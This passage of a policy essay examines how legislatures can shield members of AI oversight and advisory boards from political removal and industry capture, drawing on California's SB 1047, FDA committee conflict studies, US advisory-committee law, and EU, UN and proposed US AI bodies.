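In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to consider whether trade advisory committees needed a public health member, again for lack of a standard. The First Circuit took the opposite view in 2020, when it let scientists challenge the EPA's ban on advisers with agency grants. Medical groups brought their successful challenge to Kennedy's vaccine appointees in Massachusetts, which is in the First Circuit. A similar suit over an AI committee might therefore succeed in Boston even if it would fail in San Francisco.

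A lawsuit can succeed too late to matter. In October 2020 a federal judge found that a Justice Department commission on policing had broken the Act, partly because every member came from law enforcement. The commission still published its report, with a disclaimer about the violation. In 1994 an appeals court took a stricter approach and barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from using an unlawful panel's report on whether the Alabama sturgeon was endangered. That remedy penalizes an agency that wants to use a panel's advice, so it doesn't help a dismissed expert whose advice the agency wants to ignore.

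A dismissed adviser probably could not rely on the clause about the appointing authority. Firing someone over an honest finding looks like a clear case of inappropriate influence, but the clause calls for "appropriate provisions", which an agency might satisfy with a written policy, and it does not mention removal. After *Braidwood*, a court would probably want much plainer words before holding that the clause limits dismissal.

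The Act looks fairly safe after *Slaughter*, at least where it governs committees that advise agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies' work. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Severino* that the executive branch has long accepted that Congress may regulate who sits on advisory committees, at least when Congress funds them. Courts are more protective of the President's own advisers. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit read the Act narrowly to exclude Hillary Clinton's task force on health care, because the judges saw a serious constitutional problem in regulating whom a President consults.

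### Giving up power to get protection

A federal drafter who takes away a board's approval power may be able to lawfully protect its members from removal. But the government can still ignore the board, consult someone else instead, or deprive it of money, staff and members. Losing members can quickly disable a board, as the privacy board shows. It needs three members to do its job, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and the dismissals left it with one, as Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* reports. A for-cause clause might have stopped those dismissals, but it would not have made any President fill the seats as terms ran out.

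Some people think advisers need less protection from removal than regulators do because advice binds nobody. *Severino* reflects this view, which has some merit. A President who can't dismiss an adviser he distrusts will stop inviting that adviser to meetings and find another, so tenure may leave the adviser in office but without influence. Political pressure on an adviser also threatens citizens less than pressure on a regulator who can fine them.

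LeBlanc and Felten take the opposite view, that candour is all an adviser has to offer. A regulator who gives in to pressure on one case still does useful work on others. Companies can also challenge a regulator's decisions in court, but nobody can appeal against a report that an adviser has softened.

Which view is right depends mostly on who reads the advice. A secretary who wants private help with a decision suffers much of the harm from bad advice, and so has some reason to keep honest advisers. But when Congress or the public uses the same report to judge the secretary's decision, the secretary gains from making it milder. An AI board's reports would have many outside readers, including legislators, state governments, insurers and other countries' regulators, so the case for protection from removal is stronger than it was for the Administrative Conference, whose members mostly advise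 agencies on their own procedures.

Protecting board members from removal makes up for the loss of the veto only if it gives their advice enough influence. Suppose the Commerce Department drafts ten audit rules with serious flaws. An approval board whose members serve at will might block five and give way on the rest. A protected advisory board might criticise all ten in public, but it would do as much good as the approval board only if the department then fixed at least five. An administration determined to have weak audits might fix none, though it could also dismiss the approval board's members until all ten rules passed. The protected advisers could well do better if the department cares about its reputation or worries about Congress.

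## Seats reserved for open-source and industry members

The California Legislature reserved two of the nine seats on the proposed Board of Frontier Models, one for "a member of the open-source community" and one for "a member of the artificial intelligence industry". The governor would have filled both. These members would have voted on rules for their own field, although the bill's independence clause barred them from taking instructions from anyone in that field.

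### Representatives and independent experts

The simplest reason to reserve a seat is to give the board technical knowledge. An engineer who has run a large training job knows which audit questions take an afternoon to answer and which take months. Legislators may also want the industry's consent, since companies are probably more willing to follow a rule that one of their own people helped approve. Reserved seats also help balance the board. Without them, a governor who disliked open models could appoint five people who wanted to restrict them.

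A retired engineer with no remaining ties to the group could supply the knowledge. The group's consent is harder to get, because it requires a member the group accepts as its own. That member will normally ask the group what it wants and explain their votes to it afterwards, which comes close to taking instructions.

Federal advisory committees in the United States distinguish between independent members and representatives. Independent members are special government employees, part-time officials who serve for up to 130 days a year. They must follow the criminal law on conflicts of interest because they give their own judgement. Representatives speak for a group, such as airlines or farm workers. They don't count as government employees, and that law doesn't apply to them, because everyone knows whose interests they represent.

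The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) argues that the rules for members should depend on what a committee does and on how well the decision-maker can discount bias. An official who hears a chip maker's advice on export rules can allow for its source. But on a board with approval power, an industry member's vote counts as much as a weapons expert's, and nobody can discount it. This is a good reason to hold every member of such a board to the same standard as an expert, as SB 1047 did.

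The bill's wording is less clear about whether the two seats were meant for representatives. Three of the governor's other appointees had to be "an expert in" a field, while these two only had to be "a member of" a group, which suggests that membership mattered more than expertise. But the same bill explicitly called for "representatives" of universities and labour organisations on a separate consortium that would design a public computing cluster, and it included no independence clause there. The drafters evidently could have asked for representatives in these two seats if they had wanted them.

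The two members are probably best understood as coming from a group without speaking for it. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court read the independence of a health panel similarly. Under this reading, an industry member would understand the industry and could share its opinions and ask companies for information, but could not promise a trade association a vote.

### Who could have filled the industry seat

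SB 1047 barred members from having a financial interest in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board". Read literally, the ban would have covered nobody, because a state agency would have written the rules and the board would only have approved them. A court would probably have applied the ban to developers of covered models, since otherwise the ban would have had no effect. It might also have applied to auditing firms, which would have had to follow the board's audit rules.

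An employee of a frontier developer would have been ineligible, because a salary is a financial interest on any ordinary reading. Many of these employees also own shares or options, and one who took unpaid leave but kept the shares would still have been ineligible.

A shareholder would also have been ineligible, however small the holding. The bill did not specify whether owning a fund counts as having an interest in the companies it holds, and almost every broad US index fund holds Alphabet and Microsoft. Federal ethics rules exempt diversified funds. Without a similar exemption, California might have disqualified anyone with ordinary retirement savings.

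A start-up founder whose models stayed below the threshold would have been eligible, but could still have gained a good deal from the board's votes. Strict audits would burden larger competitors, while lenient ones would please a company that might want to buy the start-up. The ban on financial interests in regulated companies covered neither benefit, but it did apply for as long as a member served. If the start-up fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough to cross the bill's separate threshold for modified models, it would have become a regulated developer, and the founder would have had to give up the company or the seat. The board would have voted every year on the number of operations in that threshold, so the founder could have helped to raise it.

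**A retired engineer** would have been eligible after selling any shares in frontier developers. Selling can take time if the developer is private, because private companies often decide when people may sell. Someone who had left recently would have been the best-informed candidate on this list, though perhaps only for a year or two. It is also unclear whether a retired engineer would count as an industry member.

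An academic could easily have complied with the ban but would hardly have counted as a member of the industry. An academic who also consulted for AI companies would have had a better claim to the seat, but a contract with a frontier developer would have brought back the conflict. The bill already gave the Speaker two seats for academics, so companies would have had little reason to see a third academic as their representative.

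An industry would normally send a trade association's lobbyist. The independence clause would have ruled out even a lobbyist who owns no stake in any developer, because a lobbyist's job is to follow the association's instructions.

The governor would therefore have had to look for a founder, a recent former employee, or someone from a company that builds products on other firms' models. Any of them could have been a useful member, but none would have had current inside knowledge of how a frontier developer tests its models, which was the best reason for having the seat.

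### Who belongs to the open-source community

The bill did not define the open-source community. It could include a volunteer who maintains free software for training models, a start-up that sells a modified version of a free model, or a large company that publishes its own models. People also disagree about what "open source" means. Many use it for any model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are free to download. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not count Meta's Llama models as open source, partly because their licence restricts how people may use them.

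Most people who modify published models would have had no conflict of interest under SB 1047, because fine-tuning a covered model cheaply would not have made them its developer. The original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent modified copies from causing mass casualties or similar harm. A company cannot control how others use weights it has published, so this duty would have given it a reason to stop publishing them. The board would have approved the state's guidance on what reasonable care involved, and the open-source member's vote on that guidance would probably have been the one that mattered most to the open-source community.

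Meta's staff might have been eligible at first. The largest Llama model Meta had released when the bill passed took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the compute threshold. Once Meta trained a model above both thresholds, its employees and shareholders would have been ineligible.

The ban would not have excluded a volunteer who built on Meta's free models and wanted much the same guidance on published weights as Meta did. That was probably right, because agreeing with a company is different from taking its money, and a rule against agreement would leave no one from the community to appoint.

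One member could not have spoken for the whole open-source community anyway. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that a federal framework for vetting frontier models does not explicitly include open-source ones. Some people think the omission helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others fear it will push customers towards "government-approved" closed models.

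### Evidence on interests and votes

The best evidence on how financial interests affect experts' votes comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The study compared members who had no financial ties with three other groups:

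| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the company, relative to members with no ties |
|---|---|
| Only to the company whose drug was under review | 1.49 |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) |
| A seat on an advisory board, for that company only | 4.97 |

If a member with no financial ties votes for the company half the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 implies that a member with ties does so about 60% of the time, and a ratio of 4.97 implies about 83%. The money may not explain the whole difference, because companies presumably choose advisers who already like their products.

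Other studies have found a weaker link between conflicts of interest and votes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a "weak relationship" between some conflicts and votes, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. Excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes, though the group still wanted those with large conflicts to step aside. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link under a broader definition.

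Cooper and Golec also found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average member's expertise fell sharply and the committees voted for approval more often, which was not what Congress had intended. SB 1047's total ban could have similarly reduced expertise, because so many experts on frontier models have ties to the companies the bill covered.

Pham-Kanter's results are not a good reason for relaxing the rule to let a member hold shares in several competing developers. One drug company's success can hurt its rivals, so the interests of a member with shares in competing drug companies partly cancel out. But weaker audit rules could save every frontier developer money at once, and a member with shares in all of them would gain from each.

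People in reserved seats on the FDA's committees can have less visible ties to industry through advocacy groups. Most meetings include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who rarely take money from drug companies themselves. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that at 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund. At 11% of meetings, the company whose drug was under review had helped to fund the group. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting.

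Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes. But their findings raise a concern about an open-source seat, because its holder might own no shares in a developer but run a foundation that depends on the developer's donations. SB 1047's ban covered members' own financial interests. Its clause against "indirect external influence" might have covered such donations, but the section on the board did not require anyone to disclose them.

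### What removal at will does to a reserved seat

A governor who can dismiss members at will can replace an industry member with a more sympathetic one and still meet the quota. Suppose a start-up founder in the industry seat votes for strict audit rules that the governor opposes. The governor could dismiss the founder and appoint another who has publicly criticised such rules. AI companies would have no right to object, even if most of them preferred the first founder. The Senate could reject the replacement, but perhaps not until after the replacement had voted.

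The federal government's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had no independence clause. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) made all members representatives rather than special government employees. Members had two-year terms, but the secretary of homeland security could remove them at will. The secretary also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its requirement of fairly balanced membership.

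In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security named 22 members to a board that would advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. Judging by the list in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), 13 ran large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The other nine were four non-profit leaders, three public officials and two researchers.

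Security researcher Joseph Thacker complained that the open-source community was missing from the DHS AI Safety and Security Board. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, he argued that companies with closed models have a commercial incentive to recommend against open ones for "safety reasons". Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had chosen to leave out social media companies. Maginative's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders* pointed out that this excluded Meta, then the leading provider of open models.

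Thacker's complaint was fair, though the board included at least one supporter of open models. IBM, whose chief executive was a member, had founded an alliance with Meta a few months earlier to promote open AI. But IBM's interests differ from those of a volunteer or a small start-up. A reserved seat would not necessarily have fixed this, because Mayorkas could have filled it with another large company.

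On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. Its memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The AI board's members were less than nine months into their two-year terms. A letter to the new secretary, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published, acknowledged that every President may choose their own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss people without replacements ready.

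In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a critic who had served on or worked with two other Department of Homeland Security committees predicted that new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. The AI board never got new members. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) closed it and seven other bodies, effective 7 March.

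A year later, Trump chose a very different group of executives for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises on science policy in general. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 members, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and Oracle's Larry Ellison. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump left out Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is not on the list either. Only the chip executives Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD are on both this list and the 2024 one.

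The council has just one university researcher, the physicist John Martinis. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, Trump's first council had seven academics among its 13 members, and Joe Biden's had 19 among 28. Trump may still add up to 11 people, so the balance could change. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist, says the membership has historically reflected each President's priorities.

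That is a defensible way to choose a President's personal advisers, but it would be a poor way to represent an industry. A law that reserved several seats for "the AI industry" would have allowed both the 2024 and the 2026 choices, although they represented almost entirely different companies.

### Seats that a group fills itself

A legislature can let a group elect its own board members instead of having the governor choose them. In North Carolina, dentists elect six of the eight members of the state board that regulates them, dental hygienists elect one, and the governor appoints one consumer. The statute does not let any public official remove an elected member.

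The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) describes a state dental board, many of whose members earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. By 2003, non-dentists had begun to offer the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. From 2006, the board sent the non-dentists and their suppliers at least 47 letters ordering them to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The non-dentists then stopped offering the service.

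The Federal Trade Commission brought a competition case against North Carolina's dental board, which claimed the immunity from federal antitrust law that states enjoy when they regulate a market. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 6–3, holding that if "a controlling number" of a board's decision-makers work in the market they regulate, the board is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in the market itself. The "mere potential" for supervision is not enough, so a governor's power to dismiss members would not have made the board immune unless a supervisor had also reviewed its letters.

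Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, complained that the majority had not defined "a controlling number". The lack of a definition would hardly have mattered for SB 1047, which gave the industry one of nine seats and barred members from having financial interests in regulated companies. But if a state let AI developers elect most of a board, those developers could face antitrust suits over rules that hurt their competitors unless an official reviewed the board's decisions.

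The Federal Reserve lets banks choose directors without letting them control the rules. Each of its 12 regional Reserve Banks has nine directors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Overview*, member commercial banks elect six of them, and the Board of Governors in Washington appoints the other three. Three of the elected directors represent the banks and three represent the public. The U.S. Code (2010) bars those who represent the public from working for any bank. The appointed directors may neither work for a bank nor own bank shares. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Elections and Appointments*, banks vote in three groups based on size, which keeps the largest from filling every elected seat.

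The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors can remove a Reserve Bank director but must give the reason in writing. Since 2010, the three directors who represent banks at each Reserve Bank have had no vote on who becomes its president. Bankers also have a separate body, the Federal Advisory Council. Each Reserve Bank's directors choose one member of the council every year. The council meets the Board at least four times a year and can only advise.

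California could have separated industry representatives from independent experts, as the EU does with its advisory forum and scientific panel. AI developers would have elected a few advisers, and only people without ties to the developers would have voted on the rules. The developers could then have kept an adviser whom the governor disliked, and the voting members could have taken that adviser's bias into account.

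An elected member still depends on the voters. If developers could recall their member at any time, the member would have the same reason to please them as an at-will appointee has to please the governor. One compromise is to let developers nominate several candidates and have the governor appoint one for a fixed term, with dismissal only for neglect or misconduct. The member might still hope to be nominated again, so limiting members to one term would be safer.

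Elections would be much harder to arrange for the open-source community. Dentists hold licences and member banks own stock in their Reserve Bank, so both groups have a list of voters. Nobody keeps such a list for open-source AI. Anyone can join by publishing code, so a large company could enrol hundreds of its engineers. Established open-source foundations could nominate candidates instead, provided they disclosed which AI companies fund them.

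## Other ways to protect a board, and how newer AI bodies use them

Legislators can protect a board without forbidding dismissal. A governor gains less from dismissing a board member if someone else picks the replacement, or if the member's report will reach the public anyway. This approach is useful at the US federal level, where Congress probably can no longer give for-cause protection to a board that makes or approves rules, and in any state whose governor would veto a limit on their own power.

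### Staggered terms

Suppose a board has nine seats with three-year terms, and three terms end each year. A new governor who gives every vacant seat to an ally will have three allies on the board after the first yearly round and six after the second. Between those rounds, the six members whom earlier governors chose can still outvote the three newcomers. The governor therefore waits about a year for a majority after taking office just before a round, or nearly two years after taking office just after one.

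This assumes that nobody can remove a member early. If members could be removed at will, the governor could replace all nine in a day, so staggered terms alone would not protect the board.

Even when members cannot lose their seats early, resignations shorten the delay. Two resignations after the first round would give the governor five votes. Members who want to be reappointed may also try to please the new governor, unless the law limits them to one term.

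### Who chooses the replacement

Splitting appointments between several authorities protects a board even when members can be removed at will, as long as each authority can dismiss only its own appointees. If three authorities each fill three seats on the nine-seat board, a governor can replace three members but still controls only three votes. The split fails if one authority fills a majority of the seats, as the governor would have under SB 1047, or if the authorities are political allies. California's governor, Speaker and Senate leader have all been Democrats since 2011, so dividing seats between them gives less protection than it would in a state where the parties share power.

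The UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments jointly appoint the members of Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises on cutting emissions, so no government can install an ally alone. But any of them can hold up an appointment. The committee had only an interim chair for about two years from mid-2023, although a UK election and the long absence of a government in Northern Ireland probably explain some of the delay.

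A legislature can also require the appointing authority to choose from a list drawn up by scientists. Under federal pesticide law, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation each nominate six people for a scientific advisory panel, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) picks seven of the twelve. An EPA head who dismissed a member could not give the seat to an ally who was not on the list. Evidence from central banks provides some support for this approach, since early dismissals of governors were associated with higher inflation mainly when an ally took over.

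A longer list of nominees gives the appointing authority more control over a board. An EPA head who fills a seven-member panel from a list of twelve needs only four sympathetic nominees for a majority. With a list of seven, the EPA head would have no choice of members. An authority that dislikes every nominee can also leave the seats empty, unless the law gives them to the nominators' first choices after a deadline.

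Federal agencies nominate candidates for the pesticide panel, and the President can replace the people who run those agencies. A private scientific academy would be harder to influence. But academies tend to honour long careers, while many of the people who know most about frontier models are young and work for the companies that build them. An academy might therefore send a governor the names of excellent scientists who had never tested a frontier model.

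### Reasons, notice and consent

Congress has tried requiring notice for inspectors general, who look for waste and fraud inside federal agencies. The President may remove an inspector general for any reason but must tell Congress 30 days in advance. Since 2022 the President has also had to give detailed, case-specific reasons. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email with no notice. Eight of them sued, and in September federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could then have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

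A better-drafted rule would say that a dismissal without notice has no effect, so the member keeps voting until the notice period ends. Thirty days could be enough for an AI expert to finish a report or vote on a pending audit rule. Requiring published reasons is less useful, because a governor can always say that the board needs a fresh perspective, and no court will test that claim if the law allows dismissal for any reason.

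The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic forecasts for the government's budgets, has much stronger protection. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the three people who lead the forecasting. The committee has members from several parties, so a chancellor who wanted to punish a gloomy forecast would have to defend the dismissal to political opponents. But the governing party usually has a majority on the committee, and its members could approve the dismissal if they were loyal enough.

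The consent rule does not cover resignations. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned in December 2025 after people could open its budget report online before the chancellor's speech. He accepted responsibility for the error, so his departure is weak evidence of political pressure. In other cases, a government could make a member's position so uncomfortable that the member resigned, and it would not need the committee's consent to a dismissal.

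Congress could not safely copy the British rule for a federal board with executive power, because in *Myers* the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that the Senate consent to removals. States have more freedom, so California could require a legislative committee's consent before the governor dismissed a board member. A court might still ask whether this gave legislators too much control over an executive body.

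### Quorums and supermajorities

A quorum rule stops an appointing authority from removing most of a board's members and running it with two or three allies. But it also lets that authority shut the board down by leaving seats empty. No more than three of the Federal Election Commission's six members may belong to one party, and most important decisions need four votes, so neither party can make them alone. In early 2025 Trump dismissed one commissioner and two others left, and from May the commission had too few members to penalise anyone for breaking campaign finance law.

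An empty board can help or hinder the government, depending on whether the law treats silence as consent or refusal. Suppose an agency wants to weaken an audit rule, and the change needs a board's approval. If silence counts as refusal, the stricter rule stays in force while the board is empty, which gives the governor a reason to fill the seats. But if the law treats 60 days of silence as consent, the governor can get the change approved by dismissing every member and waiting.

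A supermajority rule can make up for an uneven split of appointments. If a governor appoints five of nine members and legislators appoint four, a six-vote requirement means the governor needs the vote of at least one member whom the governor cannot dismiss. But either group could then block any rule, because four votes would be enough. This suits a frontier AI board less well than a board whose main job is to prevent bad changes, because a deadlock over a compute threshold would leave the old threshold in force while the models changed.

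### Publication and the duty to respond

Guaranteed publication stops officials from burying a report, which is why the reactor safeguards committee's reports have gone on the public record since 1957. Officials can still get around such a guarantee, most easily by not requesting a report.

In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the British chancellor, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), although the office had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds heavily, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed Kwarteng three weeks later. The missing forecast was only one cause of the sell-off. In 2024 Parliament required the government to obtain a forecast before announcing very large tax or spending measures, and allowed the OBR to publish its own assessment if the government failed to ask for one. An AI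 board would need the same right to begin an assessment without being asked.

A board also needs people to write its reports. A 1990 law requires the US government to produce a national climate assessment at least every four years. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the next one. The law still required the assessment, but the officials who had dismissed the volunteers could choose their replacements.

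Some laws require the government to respond to published advice, because publication alone doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. The Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament on the government's progress by the end of June each year, and ministers must reply by 15 October. Ministers must also publish their reasons if they set a carbon budget (a five-year cap on emissions) at a different level from the one the committee recommended. In 2021 the government accepted the committee's advice to cut emissions by 78% from 1990 levels by 2035.

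A duty to explain works better when the advice is a number than when it is a general recommendation. A minister who sets a weaker cap than the committee advised has to justify a visible difference, but can answer advice to do more about home heating by describing existing programmes. The arrangement also depends on Parliament, which can repeal the Act that created the committee. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, then in opposition, promised to repeal it.

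American courts can enforce a similar duty in air pollution law. When the EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important respect from what its clean air advisers recommended, it must explain why. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the advisers wanted 13 or 14. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the limit back in 2009 because the EPA had not adequately explained why 15 was safe enough. The agency lowered it to 12 in 2012, but the weaker limit had stayed in force for the six years since the 2006 decision.

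The advisers did less well over ozone. In 2008 the EPA chose a limit of 75 parts per billion, above the range of 60 to 70 that they had recommended. In 2013 the same court upheld the limit that protects public health, partly because the advisers had not made clear how much of their recommendation was science and how much was policy judgement. An AI board could avoid this mistake by reporting, for example, that a test misses a third of dangerous models, and saying separately that it considers this too many. Officials who disagreed with that judgement would still have to respond to the finding.

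Over time, removal at will weakens the duty to explain. An administration that replaces its clean air advisers, as the Biden and Trump administrations both did, may get recommendations it already agrees with, so it has no disagreement to explain. But it cannot erase advice the old members have already published, which people who sue the agency can use as evidence.

### A home outside government

Experts who work outside government can keep giving advice after officials dismiss them. In October 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists who were helping its clean air advisers review the limit on fine particles. A year later the specialists met anyway, with help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They recommended lowering the limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to between 8 and 10, but the agency kept it at 12.

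Most of the official advisers Biden's EPA chose favoured the same range in 2022. The disbanded panel had reached it three years earlier, so newer studies are unlikely to be the main reason the official advice changed.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a permanent home of this kind. They are private, although Congress chartered the original academy in 1863 and federal agencies pay for many of their studies. They choose their own committee members, and federal law bars an agency from using a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled that committee.

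Agencies can still withhold the money. In August 2017 the Interior Department told the Academies to stop a study it was funding on whether surface coal mining harmed the health of people in Appalachia, and the study never resumed. In 2025 the Academies paid for their own review of the dangers of greenhouse gases while the EPA was preparing to stop treating the gases as a threat to public health. The reviewers found that the evidence of harm was beyond dispute, but the EPA went ahead with the change in February 2026.

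Lack of access to information would be a bigger problem for an outside AI board than for air pollution experts, who can read most of the relevant studies in journals. An outside board could not examine an unreleased model unless the developer agreed or a law required it. A legislature that puts experts outside government therefore needs to guarantee them access to information as well as funding.

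### The EU, UN and FRONTIER Act bodies

Four newer AI bodies use these protections very differently. The table is based on Articles 67 and 68 of the EU's AI Act, Implementing Regulation 2025/454, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the largest AI developers.

| Body | Who appoints | Term | Removal rule | Independence rule | Reserved seats | Power |
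|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | 2 years, renewable | Dismissal only on listed grounds | No instructions from anyone; independence from AI providers; public declarations of interests | None, but the Commission must balance gender and geography | Advises the AI Office and can send it alerts about risks |
| EU advisory forum | European Commission | 2 years, with extensions of up to 4 | None in the AI Act | None, because members represent stakeholders | Permanent seats for two EU agencies and three standards organisations; a balance of commercial and non-commercial interests | Gives opinions at the request of the Commission or member states' AI Board |
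| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 3 years | None in the resolution | Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts | None, but no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation | Publishes a yearly report that may not prescribe policy |
| FRONTIER Act expert panels | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None for the panels | None | Advise an official on licences for private verifiers |

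An AI company can send an employee to the EU's advisory forum but not to its scientific panel. But the Commission appoints the members of both and can decline to renew them when their terms end.

The UN panel has 40 members and no written protection from dismissal, but it would be hard for one government to capture. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, despite a vote against them by the United States. A government that dislikes the panel would need many allies to change its members, but it can easily withhold money or ignore the panel's report.

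Neither the EU nor the UN staggers its experts' terms. All 40 terms on the UN panel end together, so a single list of appointees could replace everyone. That matters less than it would if one governor made the decision, because 193 countries share it.

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire private "independent verification organizations", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would write procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, and these panels would advise on granting and revoking the licences. The bill leaves everything else about the panels to the Under Secretary, including how long advisers serve and when they can be removed.

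Those rules would have to go through public comment, so outsiders could ask for fixed terms or published advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership, would probably apply too. But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish a panel's advice or explain why a decision departs from it. An Under Secretary who disliked the experts on biological weapons could replace them.

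The bill is much stricter about verifiers. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether they are. A verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold it back. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing how it was responding to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. This is a good model of a duty to respond, but it applies only to companies, not to the official who receives the panels' advice.

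The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill requires a review at least every two years and a public explanation of the result, but it gives no panel a role in this process.

The bill would also limit state boards, because it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers over audits, risk disclosure or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53 among the laws the bill targets. A state can still give board members job security that Congress cannot, but a board like the one in SB 1047 would have had very little left to approve.

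Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of those cosponsors, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, helped lead a bipartisan push in September for House leaders to act immediately on AI. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

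### An industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power.

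Under his plan, companies would submit a model up to 30 days before release so that the body could test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. They would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved effective, review would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

Companies had a practical reason to support the proposal. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed another at officials' request. Both companies objected. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the proposal. The White House was already reviewing a related plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an AI regulator that would report to the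 SEC.

Industry funding is the obvious weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this weakness by requiring public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. The article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change and gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities.

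A board could lose its public majority if only a few members' interests changed. Suppose a board has 12 public members and 10 from AI companies. If two public members start consulting for developers, or begin to hope for jobs with them, people with an interest in the industry outnumber the rest by 12 to 10. The official count would still show a public majority unless the rules made those two members declare the change and leave their seats.

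The article's main remedy is to have only funds from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. This seems sensible, since a company has much less to gain from influencing a computer cluster than from influencing the definition of a passing score. The arrangement would still need a steady source of income from outside the industry.

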